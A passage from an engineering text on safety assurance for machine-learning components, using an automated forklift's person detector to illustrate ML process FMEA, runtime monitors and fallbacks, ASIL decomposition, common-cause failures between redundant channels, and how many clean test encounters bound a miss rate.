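The FMEA of the forklift's detector traced failures to conditions in the warehouse, such as an orange vest in front of orange shelves. To find out why the network fails in those conditions, an analyst has to examine the process that produced it, from collecting and labelling the images to testing the trained network.

Factories already do this. The supplier of the forklift's hydraulic valve would carry out one FMEA on the valve's design and another, called a process FMEA, on the assembly line. The process FMEA lists what can go wrong at each workstation, such as a worker fitting the seal upside down, and the check that should catch it. Paul Schmitt of Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, applied the same idea to machine learning in a 2025 online talk, Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*. He treats the model as the output of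 a process, so "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

The comparison is useful but imperfect. A valve factory makes thousands of valves a week and can count how often workers fit seals upside down. The forklift's team may train a few dozen detectors and ship one, so it has no comparable defect rates.

### The eleven steps of the ML FMEA

Standards had asked for this kind of analysis without explaining how to do it. TR 5469 mentions an FMEA "at the process level", and an annex to ISO 21448 describes the need to analyse how developers train a model before delivery. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, published in April 2025, offer a method and a partly completed template. The authors work at Torc and at TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company. They divide development into eleven steps and list several failures for each, including these:

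| Step | Possible failure | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The request leaves out data that the model needs | Define the problem clearly first |
| 2. Collect data | The data does not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
| 3. Ingest data | Readings from different sensors are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronise them |
| 4. Validate data | Dirt on a lens distorts the images | Compare readings with a recorded baseline |
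| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Standardise the cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits the training data too closely | Cross-validate, which means training and testing on different subsets in turn |
| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does badly on new data | Evaluate it on a separate validation set |
| 8. Analyze model | A single metric hides weaknesses | Use several metrics and study the errors |
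| 9. Deploy model | The team cannot undo a bad release | Build in a way to restore the previous version |
| 10. Validate model | The test set is unrepresentative or derived from the training data | Collect independent data and test in the real world |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Performance drifts without anyone noticing | Monitor for drift and set safety indicators |

Step 3 shows why it can be easier to look for a fault in the process than in the model. Suppose the forklift's team uses the laser scanner's distances as the correct answers for training, and each reading is 200 milliseconds older than the image it is paired with. If the truck is approaching a person at 2 metres per second, the person was 40 centimetres further away when the scanner took the reading. The network therefore learns to place people 40 centimetres too far away, which is more than the 30 centimetres of error the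 team allows at close range. Its test score will still be excellent because the test data has the same error. Inspecting the weights would not reveal the problem, but the team could find it in minutes by comparing the two sensors' clocks.

Schmitt explained in the talk that deployment (step 9) means moving the model from the cloud, where memory is almost unlimited, to the small processor on the vehicle. Developers have to reshape the model to fit, which in effect creates a new model. Validation (step 10) therefore follows deployment, because they have to test the model again before it goes into the field. If the forklift's team tested only the cloud version, it would approve a different detector from the one on the truck.

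Some mitigations in the paper don't address the failures listed next to them. Schmitt and colleagues respond to the choice of a wrong algorithm by automatically tuning the training settings, which leaves the wrong algorithm in place. Schmitt gave a better answer in the talk, suggesting that teams train two or three kinds of model in the same way and compare them. The paper also responds to delays in importing data with checks for accuracy and completeness, but complete data can still be six months old. The template still ranks its rows by risk priority number, although the car industry's handbook had already dropped that measure in 2019. A team that adopts the template should check whether the mitigation in each row would stop the failure.

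### The 2026 extension

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) added two stages. The first, "Step Zero", covers problem definition and a hazard analysis of the whole system. In the original version, the team defined the problem as part of requesting data and was expected to have already done the hazard analysis separately. The speakers in the Torc talk had warned that a process FMEA without a hazard analysis would be "problematic", and that its severity ratings have to come from the system level. On the forklift, the people who collect images would learn from Step Zero that missing a leaning worker could be fatal, while mistaking a box for a person would cause a delay of a few seconds. Without that information, they might spend most of their time on the boxes.

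The other new stage, Step 5, constructs the ground truth or reward signals. Ground truth is the set of answers that a model learns from, such as the boxes that annotators draw around people. The original eleven steps had no separate step for this, even though labelling mistakes are a common cause of failure. In the talk, Krzysztof Pennar of Torc described a team that responds to a failure by improving its training data, when the data was fine and the annotators had made a systematic error. The forklift's team could do the same if its instructions tell annotators to skip anyone more than half hidden. Labelling 10,000 more images this way would only train the network more firmly to ignore people behind pallets.

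A reward signal is the score that a model is trained to increase through trial and error. For example, a humanoid robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it moves might learn to throw them.

The extension also has severity, occurrence and detection criteria written for machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. Factories can rate occurrence by counting defects per thousand parts, but such a count means little for a data request that somebody writes once. "Detection" could mean the chance that a check during development finds a gap in the data, or the chance that the truck senses a person the detector has missed. Two analysts who read the word differently could rate the same row 2 and 10.

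Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues also map the method's documents to the requirements of five publications: ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448, TR 5469, ISO/TS 5083 (which covers automated driving) and UL 4600 (a US standard for evaluating autonomous products). The mapping saves work for a team that has to show an assessor where it dealt with each requirement, but it can't show whether the team dealt with them well.

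There is little evidence that the method makes models safer. In 2025, a proof of concept was still future work, and Torc had been trying the method on one of its models for several months. The 2026 paper applies the new stages to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot to illustrate their use and safety benefits. Its abstract calls the method "proven" but reports only experience, with no measured outcome such as a lower miss rate or a count of faults that the team would otherwise have overlooked. Researchers could measure the benefit fairly easily by planting 20 faults in a dataset and its labelling instructions, giving copies to teams with and without the template, and counting how many each team finds.

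### How the night shift goes missing

Failures at several steps can combine. The forklift's team has asked for images of people "across the whole range of light". After ten in the evening, the warehouse switches off half its lamps, and the light in the aisles falls from 300 lux to 120. The truck has to slow down only below 100 lux, so the detector must work in these dim aisles at full speed. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

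The data request repeats the phrase about light but sets no minimum amount of data for any light level. The people who collect the data work during the day and stay late once, so only 0.1% of the encounters they record are in dim light. That satisfies the request as written. The team then picks 20,000 of the recorded encounters at random, keeps them out of training, and tests the detector on them.

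| Light | Test encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 150 lux | 19,980 | 4 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 to 150 lux | 20 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 20,000 | 6 | 3 in 10,000 |

The team looks only at the bottom row. The limit is 5 misses in 10,000, so the detector passes. In the warehouse, though, dim encounters make up 1% of the total, ten times their share of the test:

0.99 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0012

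The true rate is about 12 in 10,000, more than twice the limit. It is far higher for people who work nights, because all their encounters happen in dim light. If a truck on the night shift has two encounters an hour, the detector misses one in 10, and the scanner fails to react in one in 1,000, the truck has 2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0002 dangerous misses per hour. That is 200 times the target of one per million hours, even if the scanner's failures are unrelated to the detector's.

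Several controls could have caught the gap, at different times:

| Step | Control | Would it catch the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Set a minimum number of encounters for each light level | Yes, before anyone collects an image |
| 4. Validate data | Count the encounters for each condition in the requirements | Yes, before training |
| 6. Train model | Cross-validation | No, because every subset has the same gap |
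| 8. Analyze model | Report misses separately for each condition | Probably |
| 10. Validate model | Have different people collect test encounters on every shift | Yes, before release |
| 11. Analyze model feedback | Compare light levels in service with those in the training data | Yes, but trucks are already working at night |

Step 8 is only probable because 20 encounters is a small sample. A detector that misses one person in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of missing nobody in 20 encounters.

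The count at step 4 gives the most benefit for the effort, since it takes an hour and can be done before any training. A team that closely followed the paper by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues might still skip it, because the checks listed for that step cover problems such as malformed files, outliers and duplicates. A large set of flawless daytime images would pass them all. The paper does suggest restricting data requests by time of day, but as a remedy for late requests that yield outdated data. VDA (2025) gives the failure to identify operating conditions as an example of how existing risk analyses miss risks.

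Counting works only for conditions that somebody has listed. If the requirements had not included lighting, step 10 would have been the best chance of finding the problem before release, because people who collect test data on every shift will record dim aisles even if nobody thought of them. A random split of the original images is a poor final test, even when no image appears in both halves, because any condition missing from the original images will also be missing from the test set.

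### A process map from a hospital

The idea of analysing the process around a model predates the ML FMEA. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) adapted a method from radiotherapy, where hospitals have long had to run complex and dangerous machines safely. Staff map the clinical process, carry out an FMEA on each step, draw a fault tree for the final harm, and design quality checks for the largest risks.

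In an example from Mercolli and colleagues, a scanner produces an image, a model marks organs or tumours on it, and physicians use the result to decide on treatment. With no information about the model's robustness, they assume the worst and rate a faulty prediction 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, a product of 240. A hardware failure scores only 5. They warn readers not to reuse these numbers, which only illustrate the method. In the fault tree, a wrong output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also overlook the mistake. A stronger review by the physicians would therefore lower the detection rating, and Mercolli and colleagues conclude that even an unreliable model can be part of a safe process.

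That conclusion depends on how carefully the physicians look. Someone who has seen the model get 500 scans right may barely check the next one, so the review may protect much less than it appears to in the tree. Mercolli and colleagues recommend more than one barrier. They want each clinic to keep its own test set, including corrupted and deliberately misleading images, and to run it regularly and after every software update. To show why ordinary test scores aren't enough, they used scans of 131 patients to train a network to outline livers. It did well on its test images, but small changes calculated to mislead it clearly spoiled an outline, even though a person would hardly notice them.

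Their map covers how a clinic uses a model and treats the training as finished. A gap like the missing night-shift images would not be listed separately, only included under the single cause "non-robust model". The ML FMEA breaks that cause down into steps but doesn't cover whether a busy physician will notice a mistake, so a hospital that trains its own model needs both. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and colleagues (2023) looked at development more broadly, applying FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models at three stages, starting with data processing.

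### What a sound process leaves open

A good process makes faults less likely, but it doesn't show how many remain. Two teams could complete every row of the FMEA with equal care and still produce detectors with very different miss rates. Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland acknowledged in the Torc talk that the FMEA doesn't determine how much rigour a project needs. He said this has to come from the system level, for example from a safety goal expressed in FIT (failures per billion hours). A process FMEA can't be converted into a failure rate, so the team still has to measure the finished detector.

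The 2025 paper is less cautious, suggesting that a completed template could support a claim that a team developed its pipeline "with the highest level of rigor". But a completed template shows only that the team considered each row. Khlaaf had already criticised earlier attempts to borrow safety techniques for models and datasets, partly because they gave too little detail to support comprehensive claims about a system's safety. The ML FMEA is more detailed than that criticism implies, listing specific failures and mitigations at each step, but the central claim about the miss rate still needs other evidence.

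The table is also limited to the failure modes and causes "that we could come up with", as Schmitt said in the talk. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), a review of FMEA research, describes this as a general weakness. Teams often find failure modes by brainstorming, which makes the results subjective, and the analysis becomes speculative when a system has no history of failures. A prefilled template helps a new team remember what to check, but it can also encourage the team to stop thinking once it reaches the last row. Schmitt and colleagues put their table on GitHub so that others could extend it. A company can test its own copy by checking how many of its last ten field failures have a row.

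Pretrained models are harder to check. The forklift's team would probably start from a network that another company had trained on millions of photographs, then train it further on warehouse images. Someone else carried out steps 1 to 5 for the first stage, so the team can't count the night scenes or read the labelling instructions. Mercolli and colleagues expect medical suppliers to disclose little about their products, and the forklift's supplier may disclose just as little. If the team asks for the records and doesn't get them, it should treat the network as a bought-in part of unknown quality and rely mainly on the controls from step 8 onwards.

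### Language models as FMEA drafters

Engineers have begun to use language models to write FMEAs, which are slow to produce by hand. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) gave general-purpose models architecture diagrams of several automotive systems and compared the resulting tables with answers validated by experienced safety engineers. The models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70% to 90% accurate at rating severity, occurrence and detection. They did worse with complicated or badly drawn diagrams and couldn't reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure. Younus and colleagues (2025) warned that the AI techniques that can automate parts of an FMEA, including language models, often lack transparency.

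The 8% matters more than it may seem to, because a reviewer can spot a silly row more easily than notice that a component is missing. Rating errors also matter, since a one-point change in occurrence can move a fatal failure from High priority to Low. A team can reduce both risks by writing its own list first, then asking the model for additions, and setting the ratings itself. Newer models will probably read diagrams better, but a score for agreement with experts gives no credit for finding failure modes that the experts missed, which are the ones a team most needs help with.

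## Designing monitors, fallbacks and redundancy to contain failures

Even a well-trained detector will eventually miss someone, and the rest of the forklift has to keep that miss from causing a collision. Engineers have a few standard designs for this, and each relies on another component that must still work when the learned one is wrong, such as a distance sensor or a short program. Choosing a design therefore mostly means choosing that component.

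### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design that pairs a complex controller with a simple one. The complex controller normally runs the machine, and the simple one takes over before the machine reaches a state from which it could no longer recover. The simple controller does less, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance.

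Suppose the forklift had a learned driving function that chose its speed and steering. Ten times a second, a small switching program would do the following:

1. Measure the clear distance ahead.
2. Work out whether the simple controller could still stop the truck if the learned function stayed in control until the next check.
3. If it could, leave the learned function in control. Otherwise, hand over to the simple controller, which brakes.

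At 2 metres per second, the truck needs 2.6 metres to stop and covers 0.2 metres between checks, so the program has to hand over control once the clear distance falls below 2.8 metres, which is just within the laser scanner's 3-metre range. With this handover in place, the learned function cannot drive the truck into anything the scanner has detected, however badly it performs, and nobody has to inspect its weights.

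But the switching program has to know the distance to the person, and on the real forklift, the learned component is the part that detects people. If the program got its distances from that detector and the detector missed someone, the program would treat the aisle as empty and never hand over control. Simplex is therefore much better at containing a learned component that decides what to do than one that handles perception.

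A short gap in perception can make a safety controller brake too late to avoid a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) tested what happens when the car in front temporarily disappears from the perception data. In highway runs, gaps longer than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by an average of 0.6 seconds and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the returning car as a new object, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions in Tempe. Collisions were less common in stop-and-go traffic, but the cars came within a metre of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

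### Checking actions and limiting speed

An action checker examines each command that a learned component proposes and changes only those that break a rule. *Safety Layer for Learning-based Controllers*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, works this way, so the learned controller keeps its full performance in safe situations. A checker on the forklift could reject any route through a pedestrian-only area, or any turn too fast for a raised load.

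The checker needs an up-to-date map, rules that somebody can write down, and a safe action to substitute for a command it rejects. Rejecting a command isn't always enough to keep a moving vehicle safe. If the truck is heading for a rack and the checker blocks a sharp turn, the checker also has to apply the brakes.

A similar check can run on the detector's output. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reviews the error-detection mechanisms listed in the car standard ISO 26262, including range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring, and finds that they can generally work as well for learned components as for programmed ones. On the forklift, a plausibility check would catch a person who appears to jump five metres in a tenth of a second. If the detector reported nobody, the check would have no detection to test.

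A speed limit helps even when nobody has noticed a failure. At 1 metre per second the forklift stops in 0.8 metres, and at 0.5 it stops in less than 0.3, with a sixteenth of the energy it has at full speed. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *How robots in warehouses operate safely and efficiently*, the standard for driverless trucks, ISO 3691-4, restricts speed based on the hazards in each zone, but people remain mainly responsible for avoiding collisions. A slow truck gives a worker time to step aside, but this doesn't help someone leaning out of a shelf with their back turned. Limits on force make light robot arms much safer but do little for a loaded forklift, which can crush a foot even at low speed.

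Slowing down everywhere adds a lot of travel time. At 0.5 metres per second, a forklift takes 100 seconds to travel a 50-metre aisle instead of 25. The company can save most of that extra time by applying the limit only where it is needed. Drabek and Kosmalska (2021) designed a system for blind corners in which fixed sensors warn automated forklifts of people they can't yet see. The warnings travel over a wireless link that sometimes fails. A forklift that took the absence of a warning to mean nobody was there would be most dangerous when the link was down, so the design has the forklifts give up some performance whenever that happens.

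### Detecting unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from a model's training data, so that the machine can slow down before it relies on a bad answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show how these inputs vary. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the car's model may have seen too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers tuned the training.

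The forklift has the same three problems. Mist from the freezer doors is outside its domain. A worker behind a large sheet of cardboard is inside the domain but rare in the training images. And the network might still miss crouching workers in orange vests even after the team adds many pictures of them. Hodge and colleagues count all three cases as out of distribution. An alarm that measures how much an image differs from the training images has a good chance of detecting the mist and some chance of detecting the worker behind the cardboard. It will probably not go off for the worker in the orange vest, because that image resembles the training images.

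The team can't use a general detection rate to judge whether such an alarm is good enough, because the rate depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose and where they set the threshold. Researchers often compare methods at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The forklift's camera takes ten images a second, so rejecting the other 5% would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average, and the truck would hardly ever reach full speed.

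If the team lowers the false-alarm rate to one image in 1,000, there will still be 36 false alarms an hour. If each one slows the truck to 0.5 metres per second for ten seconds, the truck covers 7.5% less ground. If one image in 100,000 is unfamiliar and the alarm catches nine in ten of those, only about one alarm in 110 is genuine, so the staff will soon stop taking alarms seriously. Requiring five alarms in a row would get rid of isolated false alarms, but it would add a delay of 0.4 seconds, or 0.8 metres at full speed, and wouldn't help with a polished door that triggers the alarm in every image.

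Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's monitor for the self-parking car instead feeds measurements of light, fog, rain and speed into a Bayesian network, which estimates how likely the object detector is to work in those conditions and how uncertain that estimate is. On the forklift, a reading of 120 lux would lower the estimate even if the detector was confident. This warning is more dependable for conditions that a sensor can measure, but it would miss the orange vest too, because the light in that aisle is fine.

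ISO 21448 emphasises detecting when a system has left its domain and triggering a safe fallback, according to Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. Their survey of AI agents found limited use of runtime monitoring in all four fields it covered, including power grids and vehicles.

### Choosing a design

The remaining design is to have two or more components do the same job in different ways, as the forklift's camera and scanner do.

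| Design | What must work when the learned component is wrong | Where it suits the forklift |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backup controller | The switching program, the backup and their own distance sensor | A learned driving function |
| Action checker | Written rules, a current map and a safe substitute action | A learned route planner |
| Speed limit | The limiter | Blind corners and dim aisles |
| Alarm for unfamiliar input | A measurable difference between the bad input and the training data | Mist or a dirty lens |
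| Diverse channels | Another sensor that can detect the same hazard | A person in the path |

A team can choose a safeguard by asking whether a conventional device can measure the hazard directly. If one can, a backup controller or a checker gives strong protection without anyone having to trust the learned component. If only the learned component can recognise the hazard, the team has to slow the machine enough that a missed detection does little harm, add a different kind of sensor, or change the workplace. An alarm for unfamiliar input is a useful extra, but it catches too few kinds of failure to be the main protection.

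Most of these designs end with the truck braking, which is fine for a forklift. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early systems that ran a pair of programs and compared the results. Swedish State Railways used one to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the programs disagreed, the signals turned red. The other controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings. If its programs disagreed, the system disconnected, because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it.

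An aircraft can fly without its flaps but not without its steering, so disconnecting the steering is not a safe response when it fails. Comparing two channels can show that something is wrong but not which channel is right. To keep flying, the aircraft needs a third channel to break the tie, or a simpler controller that is good enough to fly on. The fallback can also be a manoeuvre. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that takes over just before the aircraft would hit the ground, rolls it upright and pulls it into a climb.

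A car in a fast lane is an intermediate case, because it can stop but the driver behind may hit it. Reaching the hard shoulder takes many seconds, during which the car must still steer and detect the traffic beside it, so the fallback needs its own sensors, power and steering. Schmid (2021) developed methods for vehicles that have to keep operating after a failure. One method uses model checking, an exhaustive search through the possible states of a design, to verify the logic that switches to the redundant controller. This check is worth the effort because the redundant controller is useless if the switching logic fails.

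### A safety envelope for a robot arm

Fraunhofer IKS combined several of these designs in a project for Hitachi. In its *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, a simulated robot arm must move a workpiece to a target position while a person enters its workspace in various ways. The arm's motion planner learned by trial and error, which does not guarantee what the planner will do next.

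The researchers started from a list of generic AI risk factors and worked out how each could affect the arm. For each that mattered, they chose a countermeasure that could act while the arm was running. They built these countermeasures into an "AI Safety Envelope" around the planner, with self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking parts. The envelope is one way to implement the architectural protection that ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends.

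The researchers tested the system in 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the arm finished safely and how often it finished the task. They needed both figures because an arm that never moved would be safe but would never finish the task. Each countermeasure improved safety, and all of them together did better than any one alone, so they evidently caught different problems. The envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have acted safely without it, but the researchers judged the lost productivity acceptable.

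Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* that the method produces effective countermeasures. The results support this for a planner in simulation, but Fraunhofer IKS gives no percentages, so it isn't clear how many unsafe runs remained. Even zero failures in 10,000 scenarios would only support a failure rate below about three in 10,000, while the forklift is allowed only one failure in two million encounters. A planner is also an easier case than the forklift's detector, because a program can check a planned path with geometry.

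### Splitting an integrity requirement

Car makers have another reason to like redundancy, which is that it can reduce how rigorously they must develop each part. ISO 26262 calls its integrity levels ASILs (automotive safety integrity levels), and D is the strictest. Salay and colleagues show how the recommendations grow with the level. For software at level C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, and at level D it also calls for independent parallel redundancy. It then allows a maker to split one requirement between two independent elements at lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits:

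| Original level | Permitted split |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, or B and B |
| C | B and A |
| B | A and A |
| Any | The original level and QM |

QM stands for quality management, which means ordinary good development with no safety requirements.

These splits are allowed only if each element can meet the requirement by itself and the elements are sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if the elements aren't sufficiently independent, each inherits the original level. The splits are conventions about rigour, and no calculation shows that two B-level elements fail as rarely as one D-level element. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, says that the method deals with systematic failures and isn't meant to lower the requirements for random hardware failures. It also reports that companies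 have applied the method in ways that don't fully match its intent.

The split in the last row of the table is tempting for designers who use a neural network, because it spares them from developing the network to level D, for which there is no accepted method. They assign QM to the network and put a conventional monitor around it that takes the whole of level D. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends a design of this kind. It states that developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related once an analysis has removed the causes that could make both parts fail.

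This is sound if the monitor can recognise the danger by itself. A conventional speed limiter can contain a learned speed controller because it measures the speed. The forklift's scanner can't contain the detector's failure, because its beam passes below the leaning worker. The split therefore fails the condition that each element must meet the requirement alone, even if the scanner and the detector are completely independent. The worker's life would depend on the network, even though the scanner has the highest grade and the network is assigned no safety duties.

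This mistake is easy to miss because ISO 26262 doesn't cover nominal performance (ISO, 2018), although its Part 9 contains the rules for splitting requirements and analysing dependent failures. A scanner that works perfectly while its beam passes under somebody hasn't failed in the standard's sense. The 2019 paper on autonomous driving proposes extending the analysis of dependent failures to such technological shortcomings, and a team with a learned component should do this even if the standard doesn't require it.

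### When both protections miss the same person

The forklift's detector may miss one person in 2,000 and its scanner one in 1,000. Together they meet the target of one dangerous miss per million hours only if their misses are unrelated.

Suppose half of the scanner's misses are people leaning out above its beam, so that they make up one encounter in 2,000. Suppose also that the detector misses one in 50 of them, because they are twisted sideways and half hidden by the rack. Then:

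P(both miss) ≈ 1/2,000 × 1/50 = 10⁻⁵ per encounter

At two encounters an hour, that is 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous misses per hour, twenty times the target. A fleet of 20 trucks working 16 hours a day would have one about every five months, instead of every eight or nine years at the target rate.

Tests of the separate devices wouldn't reveal the problem. In a million hours of operation, the figures would be:

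| | Misses unrelated | Leaning workers included |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scanner misses | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Both miss the same person | 1 | about 20 |

The scanner now fails in 2% of the encounters that the detector misses, rather than the 0.1% assumed in the calculation. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition (the worker's posture) makes both protections fail. The detector could still pass every test in its requirements. Its limit for people who are crouching, kneeling or leaning is three misses in 1,000, and few people in that group are above the beam, so the extra misses among those few hardly affect the group's average.

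IEC 61508 has a scoring method for estimating what share of one channel's random hardware failures will also affect a redundant channel. For sensors, the estimate is between 1% and 10%, so an overlap of 2% is near the low end. To meet the target despite a 2% overlap, the detector could miss at most one person in 40,000, instead of one in 2,000.

### Evidence on independence

Knight and Leveson carried out the best-known test of whether separately developed components fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a missile-defence program and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases. Individually, 23 of the programs were correct in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in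 which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been only about 126 cases of joint failure.

Many of the shared mistakes arose because the students, who hadn't copied from each other, found the same parts of the problem hard. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

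Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its results in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original claim, which covered one small program, was that redundancy may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents, using the same specification, three programming languages and models from several companies. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together in 429 of the million cases, against 115 expected. Many made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different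 languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

They also had every possible group of three programs vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that the approach is useful. Voting does help, but one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is very good at removing the effect of an outlier like this, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three voters share.

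Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models are both wrong, so it can't be used in the forklift's calculation. But it matters for any design that raises an alarm when two models differ, because identical mistakes don't trigger the alarm.

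Using different models still works better than using the same one several times. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), all twelve models tested benefited more from being grouped with other models than with copies of themselves. Changing the programming language or the prompt made comparatively little difference. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different models don't help if they rely on the same bad information. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case from a satellite catalogue, where two checking programs imported the same table of status codes. Because they could never disagree about a code, their agreement was no evidence that the code was right. Going back to the catalogue's own definitions revealed the errors.

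*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence to the forklift's case for cameras and laser sensors. It compared which objects a camera-based network and a lidar-based one found in the same recorded drives (lidar is a laser sensor that measures distances in three dimensions). Within 10 metres of the car, the paper's figures imply that the lidar network missed 15.6% of all objects but 27.8% of those that the camera network had missed, a rate 1.8 times as high. The count includes objects that were almost completely hidden, so these aren't rates of dangerous misses.

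The factor of 1.8 isn't directly comparable to the forklift's factor of 20, because a higher overall failure rate leaves less room for an increase. A network that misses 15.6% of all cases can miss at most 100% of any group, which is 6.4 times its overall rate. When failures are as rare as the forklift's, one shared condition can multiply the failure rate by far more.

Knowing why each sensor fails helps a designer decide where redundancy will work. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that distance and apparent size affect camera-based pedestrian detectors more, while the pedestrian's motion affects lidar-based detectors more. Both do worse when something partly hides the person. A camera and a lidar therefore back each other up well in a long, open aisle but poorly when a stack of pallets partly hides someone. *Exteroceptive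 Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a software fault, such as a frozen image or a delay, can corrupt sensor data before the system combines it. That is a good reason to wire the scanner's stop signal directly to the braking controller rather than through the computer that runs the network.

The forklift's team can't settle the matter by waiting for data. To show with 95% confidence that the scanner fails in no more than one in 1,000 of the encounters the detector misses, the team would need about 3,000 such misses without a scanner failure. At one miss per 2,000 encounters, the fleet of 20 trucks would take nearly 26 years to record that many. Butler and Finelli likewise argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently when the required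 reliability is extremely high.

The team can look for the shared condition and remove it. For the leaning worker, a second scanner mounted a metre above the floor would probably reduce dangerous misses more than a second network would. If that scanner missed one in 100 of the people who lean out above the lower beam, and its misses were unrelated to the detector's, the rate of dangerous misses would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within the target.

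## Gathering evidence and arguing that the system is safe enough

The forklift's calculated rate of dangerous misses is now within its target, but the calculation uses miss rates that the team has only assumed. The team has to measure them and then persuade someone outside the team, such as a safety assessor, that the measurements are good enough.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the team stages n encounters and the detector misses nobody. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out any miss rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies:

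(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. The rule also works for subgroups of patients.

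The detector is allowed to miss at most one person in 2,000 (5 × 10⁻⁴). To show this with 95% confidence, the team needs about 6,000 encounters without a miss, about 9,500 if it allows for one miss, or about 12,600 if it allows for two. It has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans for 6,000, sees one miss and carries on to 9,500, a detector exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it gets a second try.

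The test is likely to fail a detector that is only just adequate. A detector that just met every limit in the team's table of conditions would miss 4.6 people in 10,000, so it would have only about a 6% chance of getting through 6,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to miss no more than about one person in 57,000.

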